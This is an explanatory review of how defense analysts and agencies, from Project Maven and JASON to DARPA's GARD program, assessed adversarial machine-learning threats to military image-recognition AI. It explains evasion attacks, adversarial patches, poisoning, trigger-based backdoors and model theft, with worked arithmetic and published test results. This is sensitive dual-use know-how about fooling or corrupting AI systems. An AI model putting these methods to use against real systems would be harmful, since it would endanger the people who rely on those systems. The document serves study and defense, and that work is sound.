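# How Defense Analysts Have Judged Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Military AI Since 2017

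## What the attacks are and what makes one realistic in war

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against them. An attacker feeds such a system misleading input, either during training or once it is in use. Early work on such attacks dates to 1988, and in 2004 researchers showed that carefully worded messages could get past spam filters built on simple weighted sums. According to a guide by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for fooling neural networks, the layered statistical models behind modern image recognition. A few years later, defense analysts began to ask whether these attacks would work against an army's AI in a war.

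One Pentagon project explains much of the timing. In April 2017 Bob Work, then the deputy defense secretary, signed a memo creating Project Maven, a small team assigned to build software that could pick out objects in drone video. Surveillance drones were producing more footage than analysts could handle, Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) reported. The software was meant to find 38 classes of object in millions of hours of video, according to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The classes were chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon. The software was soon in use in the field, and its users in military intelligence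 praised it, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported.

Maven used the same kind of neural networks that academics had been fooling since 2013. Commercial firms did much of the work, including labeling some of the training images. The people under the drones had good reason to want the software to fail.

### From picture to label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a public collection that researchers use for quick experiments, is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A classifier is a formula that turns those numbers into a score for each label on its list ("truck", "ship") and outputs the label with the highest score. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, computes each score by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding up the results. During training, an algorithm goes through thousands of labeled pictures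 and adjusts the weights until the correct label usually scores highest. A neural network stacks many such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between. Analyzing drone video requires a detector, which also marks where each object is in the picture and gives each detection a confidence score.

The weights reflect whatever patterns accompanied a label in the training pictures. Some of these patterns are faint, and they need not be the features a person would look at.

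Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known account of why small changes can matter so much. Take a linear score with n inputs and weights w₁ to wₙ, where a positive total means "truck". An attacker may change each input by at most e. The most damaging choice is to move every input by the full e, downward where its weight is positive and upward where its weight is negative. Each input then lowers the score by e times the size of its weight, and the effects add up:

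shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

With 3,072 inputs, a mean absolute weight m of 0.01 and e = 0.03, the shift is 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.92. That lowers a picture's score from 0.5 to −0.42, so the model no longer classifies it as a truck. If each input runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 is about eight of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which most people would not notice.

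Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its upward and downward pushes on the score mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes of plus or minus 0.03 typically move the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than coordinated changes of the same size. To coordinate thousands of tiny changes, an attacker must know the weights or have a good substitute for them. Much of the later argument about military systems depends on this requirement.

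Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent with e = 0.25, a visible change that still left the digits readable. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. That explanation is disputed. A typical deep network divides its possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so the linear explanation predicts that a picture and its altered copy will fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test in which they did not, and in which the path toward the altered picture was more non-linear than a path in a random direction. The attacks still work on deep networks, but the sum above gives only an intuition for why.

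### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model theft

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model to make the model err. Suppose a crew lays a printed sheet on the roof of a truck, and the detector processing a drone's video reports no truck, which is a false negative. The sheet is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to mislead an image-recognition model. A pattern that made the detector report a rocket launcher in an empty field would produce a false positive. A patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes but covers only part of the scene, whereas the attack in the worked example changed every pixel slightly.

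Poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. A spy at a labeling contractor might mark several hundred pictures of rocket launchers as farm trucks. NIST notes that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance tends to show up in routine accuracy tests, while poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is much harder to defend against. The same guide calls poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning from what the public sent them, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. A military model that engineers train once, on closed networks, gives attackers fewer opportunities, but it may still be vulnerable. Puscas's 2023 report, *AI and International Security*, points to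 the public data that software companies often use as a foundation for their models.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers first demonstrated one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing the labels on those images. A purchased model could, for example, recognize tanks correctly in every acceptance test and fail only when a tank has an orange square on its turret. Ordinary testing would not reveal the flaw because testers would have no reason to try that marking. The attacker must both plant the behavior and later get the trigger in front of the sensor.

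Model theft, or model extraction, means working out a model's design or weights, usually by sending it many inputs and recording the answers. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone could run pictures through its recognition software and train a copy on the results. The copy will not be exact, but it can behave much like the original. NIST observes that theft is often a step toward an evasion attack, which the thief can prepare far better with the copy. Military fleets may be especially exposed because many vehicles can run the same code. Puscas warns that control of one drone could then amount to control of all of them.

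### What the attacker knows and how the attack arrives

An attacker has full knowledge of the target model in a white-box attack and no access to its inner workings in a black-box attack. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues treat these as the two ends of a spectrum. They expect a real opponent to fall somewhere between them, perhaps knowing a model's general design but not its training data.

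Some black-box methods only require the attacker to query the target model, and recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind, which is fair for a commercial service that anyone with an account can query. An enemy can't query an army's target-recognition software. Without a captured copy, the attacker has to rely on transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against a different model. The attacker trains a substitute and computes a pattern against it. That pattern may also fool the real target, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between labels.

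Even so, researchers run many tests in the white-box setting to learn the worst case. A 95 percent success rate in such a test is an upper bound, and a forecast for the battlefield should start well below it.

How an attack is delivered matters as much as what the attacker knows. An attacker can alter data inside the target's computers (digital delivery) or alter the objects or signals that its sensors record (physical delivery). Puscas describes both for an armed drone searching for a military convoy. In one version, an intruder gets into the system and tampers with the categories "enemy" and "non-enemy", so that civilian buses register as military vehicles. In the other, a saboteur who cannot get into the system paints military insignia on the buses and other markings on the vehicles he knows to be the real targets.

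Digital delivery, which the worked example assumed, gives the attacker control over every number in the input. It also requires a break-in, and Zhang and colleagues point out that someone already inside a military network could do more destructive things than adjust pixels. Physical delivery needs no break-in, but printing, daylight, air and a lens the attacker does not control can all alter the pattern.

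### Testing for realism

Here, an attack is realistic if a real opponent could carry it out on a fielded system in war and gain from it. Success in a laboratory shows only part of that. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defenses studied toy games with no link to a specific security problem. They wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, and which side moves first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that military planners ask whether the enemy wants to interfere with a given system at all, what he could plausibly do to its outputs, what that would require of him, how the defender could respond, and what the response would require.

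An assessment has to begin with what the attacker could learn from published research, spies or captured equipment, and whether he can reach the training data, the network or only the ground beneath the camera.

A physical attack then has to work despite changes in distance, angle and weather. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patterns against a detector that finds cars from above, with full knowledge of the model. In digital tests, the best arrangement was a set of strips around the car, which cut the detector's confidence that an object was there by up to 85.5 percent. Once printed, a single sheet on the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, worked better, cutting confidence by 66 to 80 percent. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof sheet's more consistent visibility. They also found that simulating weather while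 computing the patterns did not necessarily make them more robust. Printed patches can therefore work against aerial detection, at least for an attacker who has the model, but a ranking of attacks based on digital tests alone may be wrong.

Printed patches also become less effective with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test with 540 phone-camera frames of a printed patch. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it finds objects, rose from 60 to 85 as the camera moved back from 0 to 9 meters. Averaged over all the classes of object a model knows, this score is called mean average precision, or mAP. Military drones work at much greater distances than 9 meters. A bigger patch would offset some of the loss, but it would be harder to move and easier to spot.

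An attack's realism also depends on whether other people or sensors would notice it. Militaries often use sensor fusion, which combines reports from several kinds of sensor into one judgment, and a pattern printed to fool a camera does not affect a radar. Fusion helps the defender but does not guarantee protection. NIST cites studies in which models that combine several kinds of data resisted attack, and others in which attackers beat them by attacking every kind of data at once.

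Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or system where an attacker would strictly need a doctored image to look untouched to a human, and found no compelling case. Much academic work had assumed this requirement. Armies have long used visible camouflage. An analyst who looked at a truck with a bold geometric pattern on its roof would notice the pattern, but the Pentagon started Maven because analysts could not look at everything. Once someone notices the pattern, the defender can collect examples and retrain the model against it. This favors the defender whenever the attacker has to move first, and some patches may therefore work only once.

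Finally, a realistic attack has to gain the attacker something he could not get more easily another way. Gilmer and colleagues note that a vandal who wants to mislead a self-driving car does not need to compute a subtle sticker for a stop sign. He can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. The military equivalent is covering a truck with a tarpaulin. Criminals seem to reason the same way. According to NIST, researchers who examined 100 web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector found cropping, masking and blurring, but no sign of computed attacks. These simple methods are still attacks, and a defender who prepares only for computed ones is not ready for the opponents he is likely to face.

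An attack can also help the attacker even if it is discovered. In Puscas's painted-bus scenario, the drone's operators realize what has happened, hold their fire and switch off the recognition software, so they still lose the use of the tool. False positives can similarly help an attacker by using up analysts' time on decoys.

### Realism is not urgency

Urgency is a separate judgment about how soon the threat must be met, and with how much money and effort. It depends on more than how likely an attack is. Puscas quotes a US government definition of risk that combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. An analyst can think an attack unlikely and still want money spent on it, because the harm would be grave or because attacks improve faster than armies replace equipment. Zhang and colleagues take roughly this position, judging that the attacks they studied pose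 no significant operational risk today while urging the Pentagon to invest in defensive research. An attack may also be entirely feasible but not worth much worry if a quick software update defeats it.

An institution's purpose also affects how it describes urgency. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, pays universities and companies to work on problems it selects, so it usually presents its assessments as reasons for a program. Such assessments almost have to claim urgency, though the claim may still be true. NATO's science panels bring together researchers from member states to share results and advise the alliance, and they work mostly on technical questions. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which published Puscas's report, is an autonomous UN institute funded by voluntary contributions. It writes largely for diplomats, and the report is part of a project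 on confidence-building measures, the steps states take to reduce mistrust and prevent escalation. Think tanks such as RAND, a nonprofit, study policy questions for governments and other sponsors. They are freer than a funding agency to conclude that a threat is overblown, but a sponsor may still help set the question. Zhang and colleagues chose the sensors in their study on their sponsor's advice and left out decoys partly because the sponsor preferred it.

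## The first think-tank warnings, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and early 2020, a scientific advisory group, a digital-rights organization and several think-tank analysts warned that an enemy could fool the Pentagon's new AI. None had attacked a military system or knew of an enemy who had. They based their warnings on a few academic demonstrations, most involving everyday objects, and on what they knew of war and computer security.

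The earliest warning came before Project Maven, in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). JASON, a group of independent scientists who study technical questions for the US government, wrote the report after the Pentagon's research office asked it to explain recent advances in AI. All the briefings JASON received were unclassified, most came from academics, and none covered systems the Pentagon was developing.

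JASON expected AI to become part of most future defense systems, but it called deep learning weak on the "ilities", engineers' shorthand for qualities such as reliability and maintainability. Its list included "attackability", a word that occurs three times in the report, always in such a list. JASON neither defined the word nor described an enemy exploiting this weakness.

JASON's evidence was a picture of a panda, taken from the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. A neural network labeled the original a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise to a person, the network labeled the picture a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON explained this by geometry. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a single point in a space of 3 million dimensions, and a space that large will always contain pockets where the network gives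 the wrong label. JASON thought such mistakes were probably intolerable in defense systems. But it was discussing error in general, and did not address how much bigger the problem is when an enemy searches for these pockets than when a picture falls into one by chance.

Some of the recommendations could even have made attacks easier. The group suggested that the Pentagon start from public image networks and retrain only the top few layers. It also recommended central stores of labeled data for defense researchers. Both steps would save time and money, but an enemy could download the same public network and compute patterns designed to fool it, and a thief could find the labeled data in one place.

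### The stop sign and the turtle

The later warnings relied heavily on two experiments with physical objects, which the panda picture was not.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool a small neural network. They had trained the network to sort American road signs into 17 types, and it classified 91 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. They used their full knowledge of the network to compute where the stickers should go. When they photographed the altered sign from several angles and from 5 to 40 feet away, the network labeled it a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign in every photograph. They then filmed the sign from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 miles an hour. The network made the same mistake in 84.8 percent of the frames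 they checked.

A person drove the car, and the network's output did not control any part of it. The researchers also cropped the pictures by hand, so the network did not have to find the sign in the scene.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made the turtle for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They attacked Inception-v3, a public Google classifier whose 1,000 labels include "rifle", and had full access to the model. A pattern computed for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves, so they simulated the turtle at many angles and distances, in different light and against different backgrounds, and searched for a surface coloring that worked on average across all of them. Then they 3D-printed the turtle in those colors and photographed it 100 times. Inception-v3 labeled 82 of the photographs a rifle and got only two right. The photographs were close-ups of an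 object small enough to hold, so they provide little evidence about whether the attack would work at long range.

The team's method matters more to an army than the turtle does, because a drone circling a vehicle sees it from constantly changing angles and the method shows how to prepare for that. DARPA later used the stop sign to argue for a research program.

### The Belfer Center's case

The fullest early warning was Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, which was based on such experiments. Harvard's Belfer Center published it in August 2019. It addresses policymakers in general, and the armed forces are one of its subjects.

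Comiter contrasts attacks on AI with ordinary hacking. A hacker usually exploits a mistake in a program, and the attack stops working once a programmer fixes the mistake. A trained model has no equivalent mistake to fix. It relies on patterns learned from examples, and those patterns hold only for the kinds of variation the examples contained. Because the examples are finite, an attacker can always invent new variations. Engineers also cannot find and repair the weak patterns by inspecting the model, because nobody fully understands what a large network has learned. Comiter concludes that no leading method could produce an "unattackable" system.

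Comiter's claim that these vulnerabilities "cannot be patched" was a fair reading of the research in 2019, but it is too strong for a battlefield. A defender can retrain a system against a pattern he has captured. Comiter partly concedes this when he advises the military to spot compromised systems early so that it can replace or retrain them. An enemy whose trick works for a week still gains an advantage, but not a permanent one.

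Comiter next argues that ordinary objects and data become weapons. His historical model is the phantom army that General Patton commanded in England before D-Day. German analysts studied aerial photographs of its inflatable tanks and concluded that the landing would come at Calais. He writes that those analysts matched shapes and markings, as image-recognition software does, but that a few odd marks may be enough to fool the software. The story also supports a less worrying conclusion. The inflatable tanks worked because they looked like tanks, and they would probably fool a neural network for the same reason, without any computation.

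Comiter's example about data is better. In it, an air force trains a classifier on the radar signatures of enemy aircraft. It collects the data itself, encrypts everything and suffers no break-in. But the enemy owns the aircraft and can record their signatures, train a substitute model and use it to work out how to alter them. An enemy who suspects that someone is collecting signatures can also change how the aircraft appear during the collection, which poisons the data without a break-in. Most arguments that attacks on military AI are impractical begin with the difficulty of getting inside a closed network, which this attacker doesn't need to do. The attacker does have to guess how the other side's radar and model differ from his own, a problem Comiter discusses only briefly.

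Third, Comiter names five areas exposed to attack: content filters, the military, law enforcement, human tasks that companies are handing to AI, and civil society. He includes civil society because people under surveillance might use the same attacks to protect themselves. He gives three reasons for including the military. Armies lose equipment, and with it any models stored on board. Military training data is expensive, so different programs will share it, and one theft or act of tampering could then affect all of them. Outside contractors may also label the data.

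Comiter also argues that such attacks are practical, comparing them to deepfakes, the synthetic videos that amateurs began making in large numbers once someone had packaged the method in an app. He thought packaging the existing attack tools for general use would be "a weekend project". The comparison works well for an online content filter, since the attacker can upload a picture, see whether the filter removes it and try again. It is weaker for war, because a crew hiding a truck from a drone can't check the result the way someone making a deepfake can on his own screen, and may learn that the attack failed only when fired on.

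### What the authors wanted done

If the weakness is permanent, governments can still choose where to rely on such models and how to limit the damage. Comiter's "AI Security Compliance" programs are meant to help them do this, and he models them on the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. Before building a system, an agency would run a suitability test that weighs the system's value, how easily someone could attack it, the damage an attack would do, what would be lost without it, and the alternatives. The agency might then choose full automation, no AI, or something in between. It would guard its data and models like other secrets, watch for intruders, and write response plans in advance. It would also keep a map of which systems share which data, so that after a theft it would know at once what else was at risk. Comiter wanted the programs to be mandatory for government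 uses, for companies selling AI to the government, and for high-risk private uses. In the armed forces, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's coordinating office for AI, would run them.

He applies the test to a social network's filter for extremist material. He approves its use because an attack could at worst make the filter useless, leaving the network no worse off than without one. The same reasoning would apply to software that searches drone video, but only while analysts still review the footage it doesn't flag. Once they rely on the software, an attack could make them miss a rocket launcher they might otherwise have seen.

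Peter Eckersley had gone further the year before in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018). He wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, two months after Google said it would leave Project Maven when its contract ended. He advised militaries to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary could influence its input, even indirectly, until researchers understood the attacks better. He accepted that this would probably rule out the vast majority of command-and-control applications. His advice still allowed its use in logistics, maintenance, systems design and defensive cybersecurity.

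Eckersley's evidence was a video of the turtle, a handful of academic papers and JASON's chapter on the "ilities". He also recounted the often-told story of an early program that seemed to recognize tanks but had really learned to recognize the weather in the photographs, and noted that others dispute whether this ever happened. He was right to warn that attackers could fool classifiers without seeing inside them, but the turtle does not demonstrate this, because its makers had access to the whole model.

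Rand Waltzman and Thomas Szayna of RAND argued in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019) that logistics was not such a safe place for AI, because an adversary who deceives a supply-planning system can also cause lethal mistakes. Waltzman had twice been a program manager at DARPA. He and Szayna were answering a call for ideas from a national commission on AI co-chaired by Bob Work, the official who had created Project Maven. Their article criticizes Maven for having no explicit mandate to detect and counter attempts to deceive its software, which they called "an opportunity lost".

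Waltzman and Szayna wanted the Pentagon to manage machine learning's weaknesses as governments manage ordinary software flaws, not to give up on the technology. In November 1988 the Morris worm, one of the first programs to spread itself across the internet, caused widespread disruption, and within weeks Carnegie Mellon University had a team to coordinate the response to such incidents. Hundreds of similar teams now exist. Waltzman and Szayna proposed adding machine-learning specialists to these teams, since someone can deceive a model without breaking into a computer system. They also wanted confidential reporting of flaws, and red teams, groups that play the enemy to find a system's weaknesses. Under their proposals, operators would be able to see what a system was doing and override it.

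The article's evidence is weaker than its proposals. It opens with a real incident in which an American tank brigade mistook grenade flashes for cannon fire and shot at its own side, losing six soldiers, five tanks and five fighting vehicles. The article first blames vision software, then acknowledges that the tanks had none and people made the mistake. Its other example is an experiment in which turning a revolver in a scene led a vision system to label it a mousetrap. The experiment is good evidence that such systems are brittle, but a commander cannot learn from it how likely an enemy is to find the right angle.

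### From road signs to the battlefield

Some writers overstated the civilian experiments they cited. Comiter wrote that a few pieces of tape could turn a stop sign into a green light, but the network in the experiment he cites classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign. David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, cited the same experiment when he wrote that tape could make autonomous vehicles speed through a stop sign, though the experiment involved no autonomous vehicle. Another civilian test came closer to a system in use. In 2019, researchers at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, put small stickers on a road and caused a Tesla's driver-assistance software to steer into the wrong lane. MIT Technology Review asked what would happen if similar techniques fooled attack drones or software that analyzes satellite images.

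Three conditions made the laboratory attacks easier than an attack on a military system would be. The researchers had the target model, the camera was close, and in the stop-sign test someone had already located the sign for the network. Comiter argues that attackers who lack the model can train a copy, and that attacks carry over easily from the copy to the original. Earlier stop-sign tests had mixed results. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors on the altered signs from Eykholt's project, and both still detected the signs. Eykholt's team then computed new patterns against one of those detectors, which missed the sign in more than 85 percent of frames in laboratory video. The team also tested its printed poster on the other detector, which it had not used to compute the pattern. That detector missed the sign in 85.9 percent of frames indoors and 40.2 percent outdoors.

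Attacks could transfer in 2018, but not reliably outdoors, even at the distances found on a street. Drones film from much farther away, often with infrared cameras, which may not register printed colors at all. Nobody had published a comparable test under those conditions when these warnings appeared.

Danks gave the best argument that the civilian tests might understate the danger. His commentary, *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020), was part of a project on AI and international stability at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and IEEE Spectrum published it. He grants that an attack takes work, because someone must calculate the pattern and place the tape carefully. That effort offers some protection on ordinary roads, where few people have a reason to make it, but an army at war has a reason, as well as the time and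 staff. Commanders will also want to send machines where it is most dangerous to send soldiers, and there the enemy tends to have the most control over what a camera sees.

This answers a doubt about motive but does little to resolve the doubts about access and distance, because an enemy with months to prepare and full control of a valley still needs the model or a good copy of it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND later tested attacks meant to hide objects and judged many of them infeasible, largely for that reason.

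Danks proposed keeping people involved, since a person is not fooled by a turtle with odd coloring. He acknowledged that analysts cannot look at everything, and that some sensors process images on board and pass along only what seems unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when an analyst wants to check it. In his most extreme case, which is nuclear, an attack could matter even if no government lets AI decide on a launch, because AI may already help sort the surveillance data that leaders rely on when they decide. An attacker could distort their understanding of events without tampering with a weapon. Danks presented this in IEEE Spectrum as a possibility and gave no example of it happening.

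### Warning before proof

Comiter wrote that the danger was "already here" and that time to wait for a technical solution "ran out yesterday". His evidence did not support these claims for military systems. He had a better reason for speaking early, which does not depend on the stop sign example.

Proof of these attacks would probably not come until a war, because an enemy who had found one would keep it secret until it mattered most. Years without an incident would therefore not show that a system was safe. Comiter adds that the United States was unlikely to gain battlefield experience with such attacks until it was already fighting an advanced opponent. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was making choices that would be expensive to reverse, about who labels its data, which programs share it and whether drones carry their models onboard. Waltzman and Szayna made the same point using the history of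 the internet, where security was added after the software and has lagged behind ever since.

This reasoning best supports precautions that require little sacrifice. It easily justifies guarding model files, recording which systems share data and keeping a way to work without the software, all of which would be worth doing against ordinary spies. It gives weaker support to Eckersley's advice to keep machine learning out of most command and control, because an army that follows that advice gives up a working tool to avoid an attack that no one has shown to work in the field. He also had other reasons for the advice, including the risk that automated systems on opposing sides would start a conflict by accident.

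The Belfer Center report also proposes a way to get the missing evidence without waiting for a war. Comiter wanted the United States to develop its own attacks on the AI of rivals such as China, much as it jams their radar, and then to test American systems against the same attacks to see which systems failed.

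## DARPA's case for the GARD program, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019, six months before Comiter's report appeared, DARPA program manager Hava Siegelmann launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) with a public announcement and a call for research proposals. The program paid universities and companies to make machine learning harder to fool.

### The argument for new defenses

DARPA's 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, describes an arms race that defenders were losing. Researchers kept publishing attacks that needed less knowledge of the target and held up better against countermeasures, and they found ways around each proposed defense. DARPA reported growing pessimism in the field and pointed to theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep networks were inevitable.

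DARPA argued that most existing defenses worked only against the particular attack their designers had in mind. A team that the program funded later showed how quickly such a defense can fail. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) pasted computed patches into everyday photographs, which cut a detector's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4. As a defense, they compressed each photograph as a JPEG, which smooths away fine detail, and the score rose to 37.2. When they recomputed the patches to allow for the compression, the score fell to 18.0. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a similar exercise on a larger scale, in which researchers studied the papers and code of thirteen published defenses and built attacks tailored to each.

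DARPA also objected to the way researchers measured success. A typical test lets the attacker change every pixel by a tiny fixed amount, like the 0.03 in the earlier truck example, and counts how often the model still gives the right label. One promising defense, adversarial training, trains a model on attacked inputs and works against any attack that stays within the limit. DARPA pointed out that the training was slow and did not stop attackers who changed the input in other ways, such as with a sticker. The agency called the usual measures "simplistic" and promised tests built around realistic scenarios. Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same complaint the year before.

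An agency soliciting research has to present the problem as both serious and unsolved, whereas a test can come out either way. DARPA's claim that existing defenses were failing drew on published research that other people could check. Its claims about the danger had much less support, and even a modest test on military equipment would be stronger evidence of what might happen on a battlefield.

*White paper* (2026), which concerns the transfer of civilian research to defense, cites GARD as evidence that the lack of adversarial testing is a recognized problem, not a hypothetical one. DARPA did recognize the problem, but its decision to fund research does not show how often enemy attacks would succeed. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) also listed the program, in *GARD* (2022), but the synopsis closely follows the wording of DARPA's program page, so the two pages are not independent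 sources.

### The evidence for "virtually any" application

DARPA's announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), makes the broadest claim, calling the newly discovered attacks "applicable to virtually any ML application". Its only example is the altered stop sign. DARPA said the sign tricked machine learning "used by a self-driving car", but the network in Eykholt's experiment did not control a vehicle.

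The solicitation, published six days later, gives a much narrower account of what researchers had shown. Most attacks were on still images, and much of that work used datasets too simple to test large systems fairly. Researchers had concentrated on classifiers, had published no physical attacks on audio systems, and had not yet tried attacking several sensors at once. They had rarely considered what DARPA called blind attacks, which rely on transfer alone, as an army's enemy usually must. DARPA also complained that existing attacks often assumed unlimited computing power. These admissions make the document more trustworthy, but they helped DARPA's case too, because gaps in the research justified funding more of it.

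The claim is easier to defend in principle, since models trained on sounds or bank records can pick up misleading patterns just as image models do. But an attacker still has to reach the input. Bruce Draper, who took over from Siegelmann shortly before the work began, acknowledged this when he gave financial records as another possible target and said that an attacker would first need access to the database. The announcement uses "applicable" for attacks that require a break-in as well as those that anyone can carry out by putting a sticker on a sign.

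### Theory, defenses and a testbed

DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month program with three kinds of work. Some teams would develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and how well anyone could protect them. Others would build defenses that worked against whole categories of attack, which DARPA called the heart of the program. Siegelmann compared the defenses she wanted to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. One other team would build a testbed, and DARPA barred its members from working on the theory or the defenses so that nobody would evaluate their own work.

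The tests would get harder over three phases. The first would involve a single camera or microphone, the second several sensors of the same kind, and the third different kinds of sensor together. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world.

DARPA also set numerical goals. Suppose a model gets N percent of its answers right when nobody attacks it, P percent under attack with no defense, and M percent under attack with the new defense. The main score is the share of the lost accuracy that the defense restores:

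defense figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

A perfect defense scores 1. DARPA wanted defenses for images to score more than 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. A second score divides the new defense's gain, M − P, by the gain from a standard existing defense. By the third phase, DARPA wanted this ratio to exceed 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. Unless the new defense makes the model more accurate than it was before the attack, the ratio can reach 100 only if the standard defense restores 1 percent or less of the lost accuracy, so DARPA evidently thought very little of the existing defenses for sound and video.

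The solicitation excluded attacks on military systems and any extension of the work to military data. DARPA described GARD as basic research and barred its scenarios from imitating any specific Pentagon system. Teams had to use published attacks in their research and could not develop new ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Comiter would propose. These rules probably made it easier for universities to work openly, but they also meant that no GARD result could directly measure the danger to a fielded weapon.

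The testbed, Armory, still included tasks fairly close to some military uses. Armory's *Scenarios* describes one in which software sorts overhead images into 45 kinds of scene while an operator watches passively or not at all. The attacker may want to hide something or draw attention to a place of no interest. Other scenarios involve identifying a speaker by voice, finding objects in satellite images, and reading traffic signs after training on pictures from untrustworthy suppliers.

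In December 2021, DARPA released Armory to the public along with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defenses that IBM created before GARD and the program later expanded (DARPA, 2021). Draper later explained that ART was for people building AI systems and Armory was for people testing them, including systems they had bought. The release also included a collection of defenses from Google that researchers already knew were broken, so that others could practice finding the faults. Draper wanted the field to copy cryptography, where inviting outsiders to attack a method has helped improve it.

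### What the tests measured

In the overhead-scene test, a model with no defense labeled 93 percent of ordinary images correctly. Adding the same faint, precomputed pattern to every image cut accuracy to 6 percent. JPEG compression raised it to 40 percent when the attacker had not planned for compression. A patch did less damage, leaving accuracy at 23 percent, but compression did not help against it.

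Two other tests bear on sensor fusion. In one, a model that combined radar and optical satellite images to classify land into 17 types was right 58 percent of the time. Altering 5 percent of the image area in only the radar data or only the optical data reduced its accuracy to zero. Combining sensors gave no protection in this case, but the attacker edited the radar data digitally, and painting a roof could not change radar data in that way. The other test, in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, used simulated street scenes viewed from above. A patch cut the detector's mAP from 65 to 5 and raised the number of false objects from about 3 per image to 56. With depth sensing added, mAP under attack was 14, even though the attacker could also alter the depth readings. Each of these simulated tests used only 20 images, so the exact figures are unreliable.

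All of those models had weak defenses or none, because Armory's developers meant the scores as a baseline for the GARD teams to beat. Liu and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins and the University of Maryland, did much better with a method that finds the patch and blacks it out before the image reaches the detector. They trained a second network to mark the pixels in a patch, then trained it further on patches computed to fool it. Because the network may miss part of a patch, they added a final step that treats the patch as roughly square and blacks out every square that closely fits the marked area.

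With this defense, the detector scored 44.0 on everyday photographs under attack, compared with 49.0 with no attack and 14.4 with no defense. The attacker knew about the defense and tried to beat it. On satellite images, the scores were 22.1, 27.2 and 5.3. Using mAP as the accuracy measure in DARPA's formula gives figures of merit of about 0.86 and 0.77, which would meet the second-phase goal but not the third-phase one. The gains were seven to nine times those from adversarial training, well above the target of 3. Most of the improvement on everyday photographs came from the extra training. Without it and the final step, the score under attack was 18.7.

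The defense still worked against other patch shapes and two other methods of computing the pattern, which is good evidence that a defense can work against more than one narrow attack. But it was less effective against fainter patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a later benchmark of 11 defenses, examines why such methods fail against patches that look like natural images. The team also put its patches at random places in the picture. A crew hiding a truck would put the patch on the truck, and blacking out the patch would also remove part of the truck.

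All these scores come from patches that software inserted into images. Results for printed patches look very different. In *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, printed 60 patches about 10 inches across. Each was computed to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches in public places with their phones, producing 1,011 pictures. DARPA later released the data with the GARD tools.

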